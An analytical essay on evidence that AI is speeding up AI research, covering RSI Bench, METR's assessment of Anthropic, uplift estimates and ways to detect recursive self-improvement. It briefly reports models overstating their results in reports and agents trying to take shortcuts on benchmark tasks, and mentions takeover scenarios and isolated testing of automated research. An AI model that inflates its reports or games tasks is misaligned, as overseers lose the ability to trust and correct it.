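Results are much lower on a broader set of problems. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks that about 60 AI researchers contributed to Scale AI. The tasks cover ten areas, from choosing training data to making finished models cheaper to run. In each task, an agent gets a working method to improve, a time limit and up to 12 hours on an H100 chip. The agent can check its progress as often as it likes, but its score comes from a hidden test. A score of 0 means no improvement and 100 means the best theoretically possible result. If the original method solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 71% of the gap to 100%.

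Yi and Gosai gave 13 models three attempts at each task. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7% of the gap, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or tried to take shortcuts. Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement isn't here yet.

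A score of 30% is hard to interpret without knowing how far a good human researcher would get with the same budget, because the theoretical best may be impossible to reach. For some tasks, the theoretical best is a loss of zero (loss measures a model's prediction errors), which no language model can achieve because text can't be predicted perfectly. An agent that reduced the loss from 3.5 to 3.3 would close only 6% of the gap to zero, but the same improvement could otherwise take a good deal of extra training compute. The very low scores on pre-training may therefore partly reflect the scoring scale. In the weak-supervision project, by contrast, the upper reference point was a result that a model had already achieved.

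The scores are also rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

Epoch AI's test avoids the problem of an unreachable maximum by comparing AI with people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tests whether a model can invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper it has never seen. That method has a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, although their experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' reports overstated their results.

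This is only one invention, and a model might do better with another. Published inventions also make human researchers look more successful than they are, because failed ideas rarely become papers. Most researchers given the same time and problem would probably not have found that method either. Still, the result shows that these models couldn't produce a successful new method on demand.

Anthropic says Claude matches skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is well behind them in judgement, such as choosing goals. To measure that judgement, the company found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude what to do next without showing it what happened afterwards. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, acted as judge. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice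 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If researchers went wrong at one moment in ten, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestion at about 24% of all moments.

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announces that it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher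 by March 2028.

How much the part still done by humans matters depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. This is close to Hanson's view that innovation is mostly many small improvements. If he is right, AI could produce most of a developer's improvements, and so reach the crossover, without having a great idea. But the training method in Epoch AI's test was one of those ordinary advances, and the better of the two models got only 15% of the way to it.

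## Whether one developer's progress has sped up, and why

Code counts and staff surveys measure how much work goes into AI research, but a developer could double its work without improving its models any faster. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, trying to find out whether the models were improving faster and how much of any change was due to AI. It published its findings a week later in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

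METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

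Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

### How METR measured the pace

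The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. In the forum thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redraws METR's graph and gives the later slope as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. It includes the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the construction of the scale. The scale matters because capability has no natural unit. METR has to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and if it places the hardest tasks further apart, recent models will seem to have gained more. Different assumptions, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9.

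The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's models are also nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

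Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Adding the newer, unreleased models makes that much less plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic gave in an earlier system card, to 1.9.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much.

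### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI caused 80% of that rise, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times. METR thinks other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI became the main cause during 2026. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

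The interviews suggest one way AI might have sped up progress. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

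The 80% figure is METR's subjective judgement, and outsiders can't see much of the evidence behind it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR writes that even with full access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

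Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster. If he is right, the redactions help preserve Anthropic's lead and are the kind of secrecy Hanson thought a project would need.

### Anthropic's threshold

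Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, also sets a threshold at twice the old pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating the work, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

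In February, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed in May, but thought Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as negative, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

In August, Anthropic said in a public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less definite in a private version of the report. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator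 implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

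Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the policy's condition. She works at METR, but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The case is close because METR and the policy use different baselines. METR compares the current pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI mattered much. METR notes that Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025. If so, its speedup is less than 1.9 times by the policy's measure. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic only expects.

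### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add. If each used to supply one unit of growth, the total was two. For the total to double to four while training compute still supplies one, software must supply three, making software progress three times as fast as before. If software had supplied two thirds of the old growth, its progress would need to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because she is unsure how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

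She then assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important to software research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Under these assumptions, the speed of software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra's final adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so it needs more and more labour to maintain the new pace. She guesses that after several months of this, the uplift has to be about tenfold.

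| Quantity | Increase | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2 times | The index measures capability correctly, and AI caused most of the rise |
| Software progress | 2 to 3 times | Training compute kept growing at its old rate and had supplied a third to half of earlier progress |
| Labour, at first | 4 to 9 times | Labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute kept to its old trend |
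| Labour, now | About 10 times | Ideas have become somewhat harder to find |

The tenfold figure refers to uplift in the strictest sense that Redwood Research distinguishes, which is equivalent to staff doing everything ten times as fast. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much, no matter how many people it hired.

She finds it reassuring that Anthropic's staff report a similar number. In informal Slack polls in October, which people answered with emoji, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR calls this very loose evidence, and the programmers in its first trial were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up.

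Other reasonable assumptions give much lower figures. With Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment compute, the range of four to nine becomes 3.5 to 7.4. The assumed size of the acceleration matters more. Suppose growth sped up by a factor of 1.4, as in METR's estimate using all developers' models, and AI caused 80% of the rise. If software supplied half of the old growth, Cotra's method gives an uplift of only 2.7, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. That is close to the 2.5 that Thomas Kwa worked out from Anthropic's code output.

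Cotra's allowance for harder ideas could be much too small. Suppose $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so that returns to software research are exactly at the threshold. Software that is twice as efficient as it would have been on the old trend then needs twice the research input to keep improving at the same pace. Without extra chips for experiments, that means four times the labour, which would raise Cotra's uplift of four to nine to between 16 and 36. If efficiency used to triple every year and now grows 2.5 times as fast, it would reach double the old trend in about five months. But even Anthropic's staff don't report an uplift of 16. So either ideas are not getting harder that quickly, or AI labour causes less of the acceleration than Cotra assumes.

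### More chips for experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli argues that this compute scaled up along with AI, which would cut AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR is confident in its finding about training compute, but that finding does not settle this, because a company can use more chips for experiments without changing how it trains its finished models.

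Suppose software progress is 2.5 times as fast as before, and Anthropic has three times as much experiment compute as its old trend would have given it. Under Greenblatt's weights, the extra compute would speed up progress by a factor of $3^{0.45}$, or about 1.6. That leaves a factor of about 1.5 for labour, so AI would account for slightly less than half of the gain even if all the extra labour came from AI. The necessary uplift would fall from 5.3 to about 2.2.

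The threefold figure is invented. The total amount of experiment compute matters less than whether it grew faster than before. Anthropic needed more chips every year just to keep up its old pace as ideas got harder to find, so only compute growth above that trend can explain an acceleration.

More researchers could have a similar effect. dprkay counts two of the 11 researchers METR quotes who pointed to hiring, one ranking it first among the causes and the other in the top two. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows 1.5-fold to twofold a year. Hiring explains an acceleration only if Anthropic hired faster than before or found unusually good people.

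### A late start on reasoning

Another explanation is that Anthropic was late to benefit from reasoning training, in which a model practises working through problems step by step and learns from its successes. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, made this argument in November 2026. On Epoch AI's index, the best available models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models arrived. That change came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled.

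Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents helping with research, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's later and very similar change should need that explanation. A forum commenter, popst, raises the related possibility that laboratories are scaling up expensive new methods from a very low starting point, in which case the burst of progress would end once those methods took up a large part of the budget.

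METR's internal models are evidence against a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. They don't refute nostalgebraist, who describes a lasting change to a faster but steady pace.

METR's account partly agrees, since it gives factors other than AI a large role in late 2025, but it differs on what happened next. For METR to be right, those factors must have faded during 2026 while AI took their place, with the pace staying roughly the same throughout. This seems like a lucky coincidence, but it could have happened. dprkay suspects that reasoning training already takes up so much of the training budget that its share may not be able to double again. If so, its contribution to growth would be running out, and something else would have to be keeping the pace up.

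If reasoning training permanently raised the pace, scores should keep rising in a straight line at the new slope. If AI is the cause, and better AI helps more, the line should get steeper with each generation of models. The data so far are too sparse to tell which explanation is right. dprkay suspects that the index may favour straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do.

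### A larger model

Claude Mythos Preview may also have made progress look faster than it was. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's jump in capability, cites leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic used more training compute for it than the usual trend would predict, later models might return to a slower pace. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for its own benchmarks, which would inflate scores on its internal index. But nostalgebraist finds the late-2025 change on Epoch AI's ordinary index too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

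dprkay refitted METR's data to allow for both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. It would take time for researchers to learn to use the new model and then for their work to reach a finished product, so dprkay also tried starting the new slope ten weeks later, and got 1.69. A one-time jump therefore accounts for some of the rise in METR's figure, but a substantial acceleration remains.

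| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| METR, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

METR's confidence about training compute is hard to reconcile with such a large jump at one model. dprkay suggests two possible explanations. METR may mean only that compute did not start growing faster, which would allow for one unusually large model. Or Mythos Preview may have been on the normal compute trend, in which case the later Opus models must have been well below that trend.

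The smaller Opus models, taken alone, have improved at nearly 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos models. This can't last, because the Opus models would soon overtake the larger ones. dprkay thinks Anthropic may be training Opus models on the answers of Mythos models, which would let them catch up quickly without many new discoveries. dprkay also thinks Anthropic now progresses about twice as fast as before, but that for much of 2026 it was closer to 1.5 times as fast.

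### Faster than whom?

All of these estimates compare Anthropic with its own past, while Hanson's condition compares a project with everyone else. Suppose one developer's models used to gain 8 points a year and now gain 16, while another's used to gain 9 and now gain 18. The second developer has doubled its pace but is improving only about 13% faster than the first.

This is roughly what nostalgebraist finds. Anthropic's models improved a little faster than OpenAI's both before and after their respective changes. The difference let Anthropic catch up with OpenAI and then take the lead. In February 2026, four months into its faster period, Anthropic was still about level with OpenAI and Google on Epoch AI's index.

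Tracking the best model in the industry can also mislead, because the top score can start rising faster even when no company has accelerated. If one company's best model scores 100 and improves by 10 points a year, while a rival's scores 90 and improves by 15, the top score will rise faster once the rival takes the lead after two years. Revenue has followed a similar pattern. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose.

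Anthropic's rivals also use AI in their research. According to dprkay's reading of OpenAI's published figures, model use by an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile of usage doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day. If that figure is based on the prices customers pay, the real cost is probably much lower. If every developer speeds up by the same factor, their relative research productivity doesn't change.

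Compute shares at the end of 2025 give an idea of how far ahead Anthropic could get if only its research sped up. It had 19% of the computing power of the five leading American developers. If all five used the same fraction for research and were equally productive, Anthropic would produce 19% of their combined innovation. If its software research then became three times as productive, the top of Cotra's range, while the other four did not improve, its share would rise to 41%. If it also had the Colossus 1 data centre it later rented from SpaceX, its share would reach 48%. So even in this extreme case, Anthropic would produce slightly less innovation than the other four combined, unless those four duplicated one another's discoveries.

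Even a fair comparison of slopes would not test the condition by itself, because a model's score also depends on training compute and on ideas from elsewhere. A company that copied every discovery its rivals made could improve as fast as they did without producing any innovation. If it started behind, it could improve faster than they did while catching up.

To test Hanson's condition, METR or someone else would need similar access to all the leading developers. They would have to measure internal models on the same index, date each model from when staff could first use it, and then subtract the progress that came from larger training runs. Most importantly, they would have to trace where each software improvement came from, because the condition compares progress from one developer's own discoveries with progress from everyone else's, counting each discovery once. Anthropic redacted the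 estimates of its algorithmic progress, and even those would cover only one developer.

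## Where the data cannot show recursive self-improvement

Even if METR got the same access to every leading developer and measured everything without error, it might not know whether an intelligence explosion was coming. It would know who had discovered what, how fast each company's models were improving and how much of the work AI had done. But nearly all of its records would come from years when people did most of the research, and an explosion is supposed to begin once they no longer do.

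### Extrapolating from research done by people

In his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson's rule for forecasting was "test near, apply far". He wanted to predict the effects of machine intelligence using the kind of models of growth and research that economists have spent decades building and checking against data. He didn't think the subject's distance from anything people had studied was a reason to trust an untested theory.

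Yudkowsky answered that you can learn little about the future from a theory just because it fits all the past data, since other theories fit the same data. He gave three accounts of Moore's law. Chips might improve with the passage of time, with exponentially growing investment that has diminishing returns, or with the amount of thinking researchers do, so that faster thinking would bring faster progress. Historical data can't distinguish the last account from the others, because better chips never made the researchers' own brains faster. He asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have kept to the same schedule if computers had been doing the researchers' jobs since 1970, at human speed at first and then faster with each new generation of chips.

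He compared the change to reinvesting the payments from a bond. Take a $100 bond that pays 10% a year. After one year its owner has $110, whether or not the payments go into more bonds. After two years the owner has $120 without reinvesting and $121 with it, and after 30 years $400 and $1,745. Someone with two years of slightly inaccurate records could not tell whether the owner was reinvesting.

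Hanson replied that business plans are full of such curves. A start-up could list every possible model of demand for its product, find that half of them lead to billions in profit, and conclude that it was a great investment. Investors are right to ignore this, because very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions. He also denied that feedback loops were new. Cheaper transport lets an economy specialise more, including in making better transport. And growth slows in most fields because people make the easiest improvements first. The best evidence he saw for lasting acceleration was the long history of the world economy, where growth had risen in three sudden jumps. From these he expected another jump, probably worldwide.

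Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to a real test when Hanson cited his 1998 paper, which modelled an economy with machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that the paper treated Moore's law as an outside input and left out minds that think faster than people. Hanson defended measuring labour as a single quantity that combines the number of workers with their hours and speed. Yudkowsky said that a hundred times as many people don't achieve what the original group would in a hundred times as many years, and that any manager of a software project knows this. Hanson agreed that a model could reasonably treat speed differently in research.

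Yudkowsky was right that no amount of the old data could show how chip design responds to researchers who run on chips. Hanson assumed the answer in his paper. The data can't rule out an explosion, but they don't support one either, and Yudkowsky had no tested theory to use instead. His argument about speed also left out the chips and time that experiments need, which may severely limit fast researchers. By contrast, economists have found Hanson's low-hanging fruit effect, in which the easiest discoveries come first, almost everywhere they have looked for it.

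Modern estimates of $r$ follow Hanson's rule and have the problem Yudkowsky described. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one measure of research effort to predict what AI will do from data about people. This assumes that all three inputs build on existing knowledge in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues also don't expect the shortcut of dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort to work if recursive self-improvement begins.

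The error could be large. Suppose the true $r$ is 1.25 and research input has been tripling every year, so that efficiency doubles about twice a year. Automation then makes input grow thirtyfold a year, or about five doublings. Efficiency takes time to respond, so at first it still doubles only twice a year, and dividing two by five gives an estimated $r$ of 0.4. An analyst would conclude that returns had collapsed just as an explosion began. A similar error may already be affecting the data, because OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

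Past data can also mislead in the other direction, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't use advances that help only on larger machines. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for methods suited to large machines because they kept getting larger machines. Researchers who didn't expect larger machines might have found different methods.

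Extending past progress in a straight line is biased against finding an explosion, and an estimate of $r$ made during a boom in chips is probably biased towards finding one. Better data would come from the period of partial automation that has now begun, if efficiency were measured at several model sizes and AI labour were recorded separately from human labour. As AI does more of the research, the data will come from conditions closer to full automation.

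### How bottlenecks hide a threshold

Imagine a research project that takes 100 days. If AI makes 90 days of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes ten days, so researchers finish ten times as many projects. In general, if a fraction $f$ of the work becomes instant,

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

The speed-up is 2 when $f$ is 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%. Automating the first 90% of the work multiplies the pace by ten, and automating 90% of what remains multiplies it by ten again.

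Here are two invented histories of a laboratory.

| Year | Automated, first history | Speed-up | Automated, second history | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 | 50% | 2 |
| 3 | 75% | 4 | 75% | 4 |
| 4 | 90% | 10 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 90% | 10 | 99% | 100 |
| 6 | 90% | 10 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

In the first laboratory, the remaining tenth is choosing which problems to work on, and AI never becomes good at it. Research stays at ten times its old pace and then slows as ideas get harder to find. In the second, AI learns to choose problems in year 5, people stop limiting the pace, and progress keeps accelerating if $r$ is above 1. (In practice, work would still take some time, and chips would also limit the pace.) Up to year 4, both laboratories have the same speed-ups and the same share of automated work, so a forecaster who extended the trend would make the same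 forecast for both and be badly wrong about one.

Small errors also matter more as automation advances. If an auditor reports that AI does 50% of the work when the true figure is 51%, the speed-up is 2.04 instead of 2. If the auditor reports 98% when the true figure is 99%, the speed-up is 100 instead of 50. Nobody can classify research tasks that precisely, particularly when the tasks keep changing.

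Some measures would barely change as the threshold approached. If other work strictly limits how much code is useful, as in Kwa's extreme case, AI could go from coding ten times as fast as a person to a thousand times as fast with hardly any effect on the amount of code. Staff numbers could also mislead. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, so a company might keep hiring until no tasks were left for people, and layoffs would then come too late to serve as a warning.

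A bottleneck can also make a temporary gain look like the start of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call such a gain a growth spurt. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each cost $50 million, and AI keeps halving the cost of the second one. The total falls from $100 million to $75 million, then to $62.5 million, but can never go below $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks where a program can easily check the result, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Some of the tasks that are easy for AI also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get only twice as fast.

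Judging by the current speed-up therefore biases the test against an explosion until the last bottleneck is removed, while extending the trend biases it towards one if that bottleneck remains. Data on the tasks AI hasn't taken over would be more useful than data on the tasks it has. If AI's success rate on the remaining tasks rises from 5% to 15% to 40%, the laboratory looks like the second history, even though people still do all of those tasks. If the rate stays at 5%, it looks like the first. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that there are no empirical data on which tasks are likely to stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks might slow progress.

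Companies could identify the remaining tasks by tracking how their researchers spend their time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose software that monitors researchers' screens and sorts their activity into categories such as designing experiments, reading papers and checking AI output. Employees may object to this, and the software would miss thinking done away from a screen. It would still be better than a survey of AI's usefulness, since people may not mention a task if AI does it so completely that they no longer consider it part of their job.

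### Showing that AI improved the next AI

Faster progress alone doesn't prove that a self-improvement loop exists, because progress can also speed up for years while a company scales up a new method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted straight and sharply rising curves to four measures of progress and checked which best predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which was caused by reasoning models. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long people take to do them, was growing about threefold a year before 2024 and now grows tenfold. The article predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of spending on compute.

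Even if AI did the extra work, that would be only part of a loop. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement more strictly, as a chain of systems in which each produces a positive recursive gain. A system produces such a gain when the successor it helps to build is better at improving AI, meaning that it can make an equal improvement with less effort or a larger one with the same resources. A company could double its pace of progress without meeting this definition, because it might be running more AI systems in parallel while each improvement took more work than the last.

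An experiment could test the parts of the loop separately. For example, a lab could withhold a new model from randomly chosen research teams and compare their results with those of teams that have it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7 on Epoch AI's index, so a trial comparing the two could in principle show whether the gain is closer to Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per point or their estimate of 9%.

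Those two figures would be hard to tell apart. Suppose the output of similar teams has a standard deviation of about 50% (an invented figure). By a common rule of thumb, detecting a 15% gain would take about 200 teams with the new model and 200 without it. Distinguishing 15% from 9% would take about 1,400 in each group, far more than any developer has. A comparison with a much older model would be easier. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. Over 16 points, 15% a point compounds to a factor of about nine and 9% a point to a factor of four, so half a dozen teams in each group would be enough. But this would measure the average gain since early 2025, and the gain from each point has probably been rising.

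Teams in one company also affect each other. If the teams with the new model write a better training program and everyone uses it, the comparison understates the model's contribution. It overstates that contribution if those teams take chips from the others to run extra experiments. The company would need to fix how much compute each team gets for experiments and stop teams from sharing code during the trial. Researchers already resist working without AI, but they might agree to use last month's model.

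Another experiment would hold compute fixed and vary labour, to see how soon extra researchers stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, and using AI workers instead of people to reduce the cost. A company can also increase the number of AI workers tenfold. The table shows how much faster research would go if labour and compute had equal weight.

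| Labour, with compute fixed | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of a half |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 1.41 times | 1.33 times |
| Ten times as much | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times as much | 10 times | 1.98 times |

Doubling the workforce would hardly distinguish a mild bottleneck from a severe one, while multiplying it by ten would do so easily. Cunningham and colleagues also propose the much cheaper option of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Since the managers would be imagining only a doubling, their answers might be of very little use for predicting what happens with a hundred times the labour.

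Neither experiment uses the improved AI to build the next one. To test for recursive self-improvement, a company would have to run two branches side by side on equal numbers of chips. In one, AI helps to build a successor, the successor helps to build the next model, and so on. In the other, the original AI helps to build every model. If the first branch improves its models by 10%, 12% and 15% in successive rounds while the second improves them by 10%, 9% and 8%, better AI is making further improvement easier. If both improve by 10%, 9% and 8%, the models are getting better, but the newer ones are no more help than the original. The test needs more than one round because both branches start with the same AI.

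Nobody could afford to run this experiment with the largest models, so the branches would have to train small ones, and a loop that works on small models might fail on large ones. The experiment is also dangerous, since it is an attempt to start recursive self-improvement. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest running some evaluations of automated research on networks with no outside connection.

Without such experiments, treating all acceleration as feedback biases the test towards finding an explosion. Transcripts of coding agents' work are cheaper to collect and would help somewhat. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of such transcripts. Transcripts could link a particular model to a particular improvement in its successor, but they can't show whether a person would have made the same improvement a week later.

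### Seeing it in time

When a developer's staff use its own model, no money changes hands, so even with better price indexes, a statistical agency would have no sale to record and no price to adjust for quality. The developer's accounts include its spending on chips, but they needn't separate chips that serve customers from chips that run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of any laboratory's research budget goes on running AI for research. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside companies.

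Official figures also arrive late. The European Commission's research figures run a year behind, and American statisticians were still making large revisions to software productivity for 2023 in the summer of 2026. Annual averages make the delay worse. If AI progress became ten times as fast on 1 October, the average pace for that year would be only 3.25 times the old one, and the public would not see that figure until the following year. At ten times the old pace, a report 18 months out of date omits progress that would previously have taken 15 years.

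Independent assessors work faster, but perhaps not fast enough. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and at the tenfold pace, more than two years' worth of progress would happen in that time. Hanson argued against a scenario in which a takeover happens within weeks, so a study of that length could begin before such a takeover and finish after it.

All of these delays bias the test against finding an explosion, but some of the most useful indicators could be available almost at once. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of research automation, including how a company divides its compute between activities and its research spending between computing power and people. Automation should shift compute towards running AI internally, and a company could track that daily once it had a system for classifying its computing jobs. The share of research spending that goes to computing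 power is easier to report, but it is harder to interpret because it also rises when a company trains a larger model.

The law doesn't yet require much of this. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies should measure. They suggest standard reports to governments and auditors, including how research budgets are divided between people, experiments and AI labour. They also suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, and cite as models the American agencies that supervise nuclear power stations and banks. Auditors working on site could notice a change within days.

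### Who reports, and why

The people with the best data also have the most to gain or lose from what it shows. In 2008, Yudkowsky said that investors have a motive to exaggerate how remarkable their projects are. He added that he would be suspicious of an UberTool that talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really expected to take over the world wouldn't behave that way.

AI companies now have reasons to advertise acceleration. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw "early signs" of AI building itself. The company had shared the research agenda containing this claim with Axios before publishing it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Such statements suggest to investors and recruits that the company is winning. They may also be sincere, and a company that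 worries about the risks has good reason to warn people.

Companies have equally good reasons to withhold data. Details could help competitors, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence, and could alarm the public or bring on regulation. Chan, Padarath and colleagues assess how sensitive each of their proposed measures would be. They expect companies to share good benchmark results willingly and perhaps leave out weak ones. Figures on AI's part in major decisions, such as whether to start a training run, would be highly sensitive, and individual researchers might understate AI's role to protect their reputations. Benchmark scores are therefore the easiest figures to get, but they provide the least information about how research happens inside a company.

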